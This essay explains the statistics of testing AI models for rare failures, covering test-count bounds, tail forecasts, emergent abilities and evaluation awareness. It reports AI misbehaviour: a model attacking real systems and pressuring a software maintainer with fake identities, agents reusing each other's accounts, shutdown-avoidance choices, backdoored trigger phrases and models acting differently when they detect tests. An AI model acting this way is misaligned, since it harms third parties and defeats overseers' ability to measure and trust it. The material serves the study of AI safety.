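In 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster gave the example of a political scientist asked for the probability that Norway will be a democracy and not a dictatorship in the year 3000. One could certainly get an answer, but Elster doubted that anyone would even think of acting on it. Nothing anyone knows about Norwegian politics is much of a guide to what it will be like in nearly a thousand years, even though the political scientist could satisfy all of Savage's postulates and bet at the stated odds. Kaplan makes a similar point that someone who says 0.8 because they must say something doesn't thereby have a reason for saying 0.8.

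Whether an assessor can produce a probability is a separate question from whether there is enough evidence behind it to act on. Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage addressed the first question by showing how to get probabilities out of people and how those probabilities should fit together. Their arguments don't make the probabilities well informed. An assessor who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 40% can both be entirely coherent. Elga, who thinks rationality requires a sharp credence, says this leaves open whether people with the same evidence must have the same one. Savage himself saw a difficulty in that people feel surer of some of their probabilities than others, but neither his theory nor any other he knew of made this idea precise.

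Even a developer that accepts the whole Bayesian case has to ask what its figures are based on. Suppose an assessment assigns a probability of 0.1% both to a harmful answer to a typical request and to loss of control. The first figure comes from 100 failures in 100,000 sampled requests, and another thousand tests would barely change it. The second comes from a committee's discussion, and the committee might raise it tenfold after reading one persuasive memo.

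How much evidence a probability needs depends on what the developer wants to use it for. A rough guess is fine for deciding which of two minor faults to fix first, since one has to be first and a mistake would do little harm. It is much less adequate as the main reason for a release that the developer can't undo. Ellsberg imagined someone who kept worrying about how little they knew, and an impatient follower of Savage who told them to stop whining and use their best estimate. The worrier replied that they would "back it if we were betting with pennies", but that with important stakes they also wanted to know how much they could reasonably expect to lose.

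## What testing can measure about rare failures

Anyone estimating how much they could lose by releasing a model needs to know how often it could fail and still have passed its tests. For one kind of failure, that rate can be calculated precisely if the tests were independent random draws from the mix of requests the model will receive in use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a proportion *p* of requests. It handles a randomly drawn request correctly with probability 1 − *p*, so it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the developer's 10,000 tests, the chances are:

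| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 10,000 tests | Failures per day at a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1,000 |

The upper limit is the failure rate *p* at which *n* tests would have had only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces its formal statement to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 10,000 tests with no failures, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which allows 300,000 failures a day at a billion requests a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer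 would need three billion tests with no failures.

The developer can say "with 95% confidence" that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. This means that a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test, not that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. Demanding 99% confidence only raises the limit from 3/*n* to 4.6/*n*, so the number of tests matters much more than the choice of confidence level. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard exact method gives a lower limit of zero when the tests find no failures, so they can't show whether the fault exists at all.

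The limit applies only to the kind of case the testers sampled. For example, *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turns plain English into a formal language for engineering designs. After repeated rounds of correction, all 604 test cases ended without an error, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. That figure covers cases from the same mixture of prompts and models, not anything else an engineer might type.

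A clean record can still be strong evidence about common failures. Kaur looked at eight widely used test suites of 250 to 2,100 items each. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, a clean result is about 14 times as likely with a model that fails on 1 request in 200 as with one that fails on 1 in 100. AdvBench is much less useful for distinguishing a rate of 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 1,000, because a clean result is then only 1.3 times as likely with the safer model. If developers want a model that fails on 1 request in 100 to have less than a 5% chance of passing, they need 299 tests, and seven of the eight suites are large enough. For a model that fails on 1 in 10,000, they need almost 30,000 tests.

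### What counts as one test

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but test suites often contain many variations on the same request. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so the extra versions add little information. Statisticians commonly correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tests in each group of similar tests and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. If the developer's 10,000 tests came in groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 2,900 independent tests, and the upper limit would rise from 3 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation, but any positive correlation makes a model more likely to pass every test by luck.

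Developers don't always make clear what they counted. Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot, that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't say how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which would have been more useful because users receive responses.

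Counting is harder still when an expert attacks the model and adapts each attempt to the last reply. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one test, even if it contains a hundred prompts. One such test can be very informative. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. To get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 4,400 randomly drawn prompts with no failures. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The developer can estimate the success rate against dangerous models by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur found that laboratories routinely build such models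 but almost never report the result. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to estimate, because someone has to decide which models are acceptable.

### Two forecasts from the same tests

For a serious harm, the developer may care less about the failure rate than about whether the model will get through its first day without a failure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of no failure in the next *n* tasks. The rule of three doesn't provide this probability. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a day without failures is practically impossible, and at a rate of zero it is certain. To get a single probability, an assessor needs a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the tests.

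Suppose one assessor starts with a uniform prior, so that every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of passing *n* tests is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of passing *n* tests and then handling *m* further requests without a failure is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of *m* clean requests after *n* clean tests:

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

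After 10,000 tests, the first assessor puts the chance of no failure in a further billion requests at about 1 in 100,000. This assessor is therefore almost sure that the model will fail on its first day.

A second assessor thinks the fault may well not exist, so puts half the prior on a failure rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half uniformly between 0 and 1. A model without the fault is certain to pass the tests, while a model whose failure rate is drawn from the uniform half has a 1 in 10,001 chance of passing. The clean record therefore raises the odds that there is no fault from even to 10,001 to 1. This assessor's probability of no failure in the next billion requests is about 0.9999.

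Other priors give results in between. For example, an assessor could assign equal probability to every tenfold range of failure rates between some very low rate and 1.

| Prior for the failure rate | Chance of no failure in the next billion requests |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.00001 |
| Equal weight on each tenfold range, down to 1 in a trillion | 0.35 |
| Equal weight on each tenfold range, down to 1 in a quadrillion | 0.53 |
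| Half on exactly zero, half uniform | 0.9999 |

All of these assessors saw the same tests and applied Bayes' rule correctly, and each is at least 99% sure that the next 100 requests will go well. They disagree about a billion requests because 10,000 tests can't distinguish between a failure rate of one in a million, one in a trillion and zero, so the results leave their original opinions about those rates almost unchanged. A clean record measures how the model behaves over roughly as many requests as the testers tried. Beyond that, the forecast depends more and more on judgement. With the uniform prior, the developer would need a billion clean tests to reach an even chance of a clean first day.

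The second assessor can still have good reason to put a lot of weight on zero, for example if the failure is that the model prints a certain password and a simple filter deletes that password from every answer. That reason comes from knowing how the system works, so the assessor should defend it on those grounds instead of presenting 0.9999 as a test result. An exact zero is harder to defend for harmful text in general, because a language model that picks its words at random gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. The assessor would have to argue that this probability is too small to matter.

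Priors also affect how much testing is enough. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who thinks a model is equally likely to fail on 1 request in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000. If the regulator regards only the higher rate as unsafe, it should require about 92,000 tests with no failures before allowing a release. If it had initially thought the lower rate ten times as likely as the higher one, it would need only about 46,000.

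### How close each request comes to failing

A test that records only whether an answer was harmful doesn't show how likely a harmful answer was. Because language models usually pick their words partly at random, a model might refuse the same request 9,999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour the request's elicitation probability. A model will probably pass a single test on a request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100, but that request is much more worrying than one with a probability of 1 in a trillion.

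Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing one answer per request can miss many failures. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few answers per request, but less safe after 1,000. Results like these are evidence against a prior that puts half its weight on a failure rate of zero, at least for models and harms of this kind.

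Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely and sampled from this unsafe version. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, if the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 samples and the unsafe version gives it once in 10, each occurrence gets a weight of 1 in 10,000. A thousand samples from the unsafe version would contain about 100 occurrences, and adding up their weights and dividing by 1,000 recovers the original probability of 1 in 100,000.

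The method produced roughly the same estimates as brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, and it relies on an automated judge to recognise harmful answers. The judge can make mistakes.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, their estimate for Phi-4 went from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An assessor therefore can't learn much from one wording of each request, however precisely they measure its elicitation probability. They need to know how the probabilities vary over all the requests the system might receive, and especially how high they go.

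### Extrapolating to the worst request

Jones and colleagues found a way to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large deployment from a much smaller test. It has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of requests from the distribution expected in use, and estimate each one's elicitation probability *p*.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises and spreads out the very small values.
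3. Rank the scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a sample of 1,000, about one request in 1,000 should score as high as the top one, and about one in 100 as high as the tenth.
4. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line. To forecast the worst of 100,000 requests, read off the score that one request in 100,000 should reach, and convert it back into a probability.

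Suppose that among 1,000 test requests the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in 1,000,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the line passes exactly through these two points. When the number of requests rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the number of zeros in the highest probability falls by a third, from six to four. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase also reduces the number of zeros by a third.

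| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

A test in which a model would almost certainly produce no harmful answers can still lead to a forecast that a million requests will include one that elicits a harmful answer about one time in 15.

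Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. Hydrologists use this branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of ordinary values. Jones and colleagues assumed that their scores belong to the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line once the score is high enough. The theory doesn't guarantee that the scores are of this type, or that ten points from a small test are far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues supported the choice partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and partly by checking whether the forecasts worked.

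Small changes in the test can shift the forecast a lot. If the highest probability in the example had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 requests would have been about 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 60. Using ten points instead of two makes the line steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are still sensitive to which requests happen to be in the test.

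The same line also gives the chance that at least one request in a deployment gets a harmful answer. That chance can be high even when no single request is likely to get one. If a million requests each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, covering 19 topics. They had a language model write 100,000 requests per topic, then split these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for deployment. The target models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both released in 2024, and their base models.

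For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each test and used it to forecast the highest scores. This baseline relies mostly on ordinary requests, while the tail fit uses only the ten worst. In the table, an average log error of 1 means that a forecast was typically wrong by a factor of 10, and an error of 2 means a factor of 100.

| Forecast | Tail fit | Bell-curve baseline |
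|---|---|---|
| Worst request: average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst request: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of requests above a danger threshold: average log error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 tests: average log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail fit was clearly better, and it was less likely to make a model look safer than it was. Its forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But its average log error was 1.7, which corresponds to a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by an average factor of at least about 3,000. A developer using one of these forecasts would usually get a reasonable estimate and occasionally a very bad one, without knowing which it was.

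In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues saved computation by calculating the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence, although it could give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average log error was only 0.17, and they correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. These results are encouraging, but the experiment covered only 10,000 requests per topic and left out topics on which the model had already failed badly in a small test.

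They also tried the method on behaviour that doesn't depend on a hostile user. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of choosing the bad option was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 when no instructions in the test had made the bad option more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do in a real task.

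All of these results depend on test requests and deployment requests coming from the same distribution, which may not hold once attackers adapt to a model. The experiments also covered only deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. A developer with 10,000 tests and a billion requests a day would be extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but they couldn't check, because finding the true answer would have taken millions to billions of requests.

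The forecast can fail even when test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested it on eleven open models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, using 85,601 real chatbot requests that a moderation system had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently better or worse.

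These figures probably make the method look worse than it usually is, since the test sets had only 44 requests and the range covers only the least favourable deployment size for each model. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 test requests and five other measures, such as answer length, the forecasts were too high on average for four of the five measures. But they identified a problem that better curve fitting can't solve. In one of their experiments, a special kind of attack made up 0.32% of requests. A test set of 44 had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test set has none, its ten highest scores come only from ordinary requests, so the line fitted to them doesn't account for the attack.

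Schwarzer and Niekum therefore proposed changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They trained a small model so that its worst scores would fall on the line. In their main language experiment, this cut the squared forecast error on new examples by a factor of about 60. A more cautious version, which changed the model as little as possible, improved forecasts on real toxic requests about threefold. They haven't tried training models with more than 8 billion parameters.

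### Probabilities too small to sample

A related line of research tries to estimate tiny failure rates directly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low-probability estimation. Given a model and an exact description of how its inputs are generated, they ask how often a random input will lead to a particular output. If the rate is far below 1/*n*, a random sample of *n* inputs will almost always contain no examples, so the sample can't distinguish between such rates, even when one is one in 10 billion and the other is one in 100 billion billion.

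To find out whether other methods do better, Wu and Hilton needed cases where they knew the true failure rate. They used very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial kinds of input, such as random strings of English words or fragments of computer code. A "failure" meant that the model chose a particular next word or word fragment. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind and selected outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 runs.

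Two of the methods used importance sampling on the inputs. They searched for inputs that made the target output more likely, sampled those more often, and corrected for the oversampling. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, without needing to find any failures. One of these split each set of activations into two parts and recombined every first part with every second part, turning *n* real samples into *n*² artificial ones, or about 4.3 billion with the full budget. This works well only if the two parts vary independently.

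Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method. The fourth method, which fitted a bell curve, was barely better than always guessing the same number. Wu and Hilton were still interested in methods that don't have to find a failure, because finding one is sometimes practically impossible. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but anyone can easily estimate the probability of that code by treating the output as random. A dangerous behaviour with a secret trigger could be similarly hard to find.

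Researchers also have to decide how to score estimates. Wu and Hilton used a formula that depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimated one. An estimate that is ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one that is ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and importance sampling often returns zero when the search finds nothing. To deal with this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A developer couldn't do the same, because it wouldn't know the true probabilities.

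In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) proposed a score that gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Whatever the user chooses, an estimator gets the best expected score by reporting its best estimate.

They also introduced a new method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, could be the last of nine stages that each have a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before, and nine chances of 1 in 10 are much easier to estimate than a single chance of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates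 counted much more heavily, the recombination method did best because it tends to overestimate. The choice of method therefore depends partly on what is at stake, since a developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer a less accurate method that errs on the side of caution.

Parulekar and Liu used the same one- to four-layer models as Wu and Hilton, and nobody knows whether their results would hold for models as large as those companies release. The inputs were strings of independently chosen words or fragments instead of real conversations, and the outputs were single words or fragments, not harmful plans or instructions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) deals with whole passages of text, but its experiments were about the readability of a model's short stories. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate.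 Even their reference values are uncertain for the rarest outputs. An output with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which leaves a standard error of about 48%.

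## Emergent behaviour and unlimited inputs

All of these estimates require drawing inputs at random, and a common objection is that this can't work for anything as large and open-ended as a language model. Arvan (2025), a philosopher, made this objection in the *Scientific American* article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He noted that people can put a model with about 100 billion artificial neurons and 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in infinitely many situations, and that researchers will only ever see how it behaves in a tiny fraction of them. For example, no test has shown what a model would do with real power over critical infrastructure, because no model has had it. Arvan concluded that safe, aligned models are not within reach. People often add that since nobody can list everything a model might do, nobody can give a probability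 that it will do something harmful.

### Why the number of possible inputs doesn't matter

Testing can put a limit on a model's failure rate even when its possible inputs are unlimited. The rule of three doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs or parameters, so the limit after 10,000 clean tests is 3 in 10,000 whether the model could receive a million different requests or infinitely many. Opinion polls rely on the same fact. A random sample of 1,000 voters is about as informative in the United States as in Norway, although the American electorate is far larger.

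Because a model can receive an unlimited number of inputs, testing alone cannot guarantee that it will never fail. Computer scientists have also proved that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever fail. But a sample can support the much weaker claim that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests.

*Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a forum essay, suggests that predicting the behaviour of advanced AI may be strictly impossible. Even if individual outputs can't be predicted, it may still be possible to predict their frequencies, as Wu and Hilton's example of the cryptographic hash shows.

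### When use differs from testing

Arvan's point about critical infrastructure is stronger than the argument from size, because the tests contain no such cases, and a sample can't bound the failure rate on cases it couldn't have included. A failure rate depends on both the model and the distribution of inputs. Suppose the model fails on input *x* with probability *f*(*x*), and *x* makes up a share *t*(*x*) of the tests and *u*(*x*) of real use. The failure rate in testing is the sum of *t*(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all inputs, and the rate in use is the sum of *u*(*x*)*f*(*x*). If no input is more than *k* times as common in use as in testing, the rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in testing.

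With a *k* of 10, the 10,000 clean tests still give an upper limit of 3 in 1,000. So a developer can set a limit without knowing exactly what people will ask, as long as it knows how far its tests could be from real use. Often nobody knows how far that is, which is the serious argument against giving a probability.

Attackers make *k* very large. If a fault affects one ordinary request in a million, ordinary users will rarely encounter it, but someone who has found such a request can send it every time and publish it for others to send. A *k* of a million turns the limit of 3 in 10,000 into 300, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. Honest use also changes after release, as customers find new tasks for the model, connect it to email or payment systems and stop checking work they have come to trust. Inputs that were absent from the sample can then become routine.

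Agents are models that carry out long tasks one action at a time. They partly create their own inputs, because each action affects what they see next. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems over the internet during a test of its hacking ability, though its reasoning mostly described them as simulated. Anthropic later showed the evidence from that run, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognised evidence that a system was real in only about 1% of its actions.

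Anthropic also restarted the run near harmful actions and inserted a reminder of which systems the task covered. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. An assessor who tested single steps would therefore have thought the model much more careful than it was over a long task. Testing whole runs avoids this mistake, but each run in Anthropic's incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At that length, 10,000 runs would take at least 100,000 hours of model time.

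A record of safe earlier models is also weak evidence about a new one, because the developer has deliberately changed the new model's size, data or training, so it isn't a random draw from a population of models. When Anthropic put several of its models through a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the four from the 4.6 to 4.8 generations took a severely harmful action in 21% to 39% of runs, and Mythos 5 did so in 82%. Even if Anthropic had already had the four earlier figures, a prediction based on the highest of them would have been less than half the rate measured for Mythos 5.

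### Abilities that appear with scale

A new model may also do things that no earlier model did. Researchers call this emergence, and they use the word for two different findings, one about abilities and the other about misbehaviour.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones wouldn't have predicted it. One example is arithmetic with numbers of a few digits. Small versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, got almost nothing right, but accuracy jumped at around 13 billion parameters. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a series of models that can't plan a cyberattack is weak evidence that the next, larger model can't either.

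Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric can create the jump. Many tests give credit only for a fully correct answer. If an answer has ten parts and the model gets each part right independently with probability *p*, the chance that the whole answer is correct is *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each part | Chance that all ten are right |
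|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As models grow, their accuracy on each part of an answer may rise smoothly while their score for complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of these jumps became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics that treat an answer as either right or wrong. Small test sets add to the effect, since a model that gets 0.1% of complete answers right has an 82% chance of scoring zero on 200 questions.

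The jumps can still be harmful. If an attack fails unless all ten of its steps work, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the victim. But an assessor who tracks each step separately can anticipate the jump.

Later work found that a better metric doesn't always remove the jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even with a smooth metric. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probability the model gives to the wrong options as well as the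 right one, and the former is hard to extrapolate.

To predict the scale at which an ability emerges, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task, which made the jump in performance happen at a smaller scale. They used the size of this shift to estimate where the jump would happen without the extra training. In some cases they could predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

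So these abilities seem predictable in principle, even though researchers did not predict them. Once one model has crossed a threshold like the one Du and colleagues describe, researchers can check whether others have crossed it too. It is harder to predict when the first model will cross it, because earlier models' scores may not show that the threshold is near, and a forecast that extends four times further may still not cover the next generation of models.

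### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Betley and colleagues (2025) described the other kind in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about violence, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions on unrelated subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that recommended enslaving humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%.

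The insecure code wasn't enough by itself to cause this. Training on the same code had almost no effect on the model when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only after a particular trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it. An assessor who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed this model.

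Later research reproduced the effect and helped explain it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reported it at rates of up to 40% in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, and found it even in a model with half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) identified a likely mechanism in patterns of GPT-4o's internal activations that correspond to something like a villainous character. The narrow training strengthened these patterns, and adjusting them directly increased or reduced the misbehaviour. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) argued that a general tendency to give harmful answers is a simpler and more stable way to fit the training examples than a tendency confined to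 one subject.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. Before publication, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. The effect is now fairly easy to test for when there is no hidden trigger, since 14 random questions have a better than 95% chance of revealing a failure rate of 20%. But until 2025, researchers had little reason to put such questions to a model that had only learned to write bad code. Nobody has a complete list of the other narrow kinds of training that might have broad effects.

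### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness can make a measured failure rate misleading even when the test requests are representative of real use. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 in 100 requests when it believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If it never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in use will be ten times higher. Running more tests would make the measurement more precise without correcting this error.

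Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

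These figures depend on how the researchers ask. Questions chosen because they worked well on one model understated the ability of others by up to 8 percentage points. The transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not resemble any one developer's traffic. Li and colleagues also measured what a model can tell when asked, and it may not consider the question unless asked. They regard the result as an upper limit on awareness during a task if the model answers honestly, but nobody has checked whether it does.

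Testers can instead look for signs in a model's written reasoning that it suspects a test. This gives a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without writing that down. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models with no instructions about their situation identified it as a test about as often as models told they were in real use, or more often. Material in the style of AI researchers raised the rate by 13% to 27%. Testers' writing style may therefore reveal a test even when their instructions describe real use.

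Testers can try to find out which part of a test reveals that it is a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) started from real coding work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They summarised the tasks and ran them again in the artificial setting used for testing. If a model takes the rerun for a test but not the original, the setting is probably responsible, whereas if it is equally likely to take either for a test, the cause is probably the task.

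Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for because it can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that suspects a test of its values may behave well, while one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do harmful things because it expects nobody to get hurt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem, who artificially changed how aware models were of being tested. The models' behaviour changed by different amounts and in different directions. An assessor may therefore not know whether a measured rate of harmful behaviour is too low or too high.

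### The cyber-testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it used to test hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran seven models 122 times in total, with internet access open and the developers' misuse filters switched off, to find out the most the models could do. In 10 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

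Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. The tenth was one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 43 runs had been independent random draws, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be about 10% to 36%. But one agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, so nine in 43 is best read as a count for this setting only.

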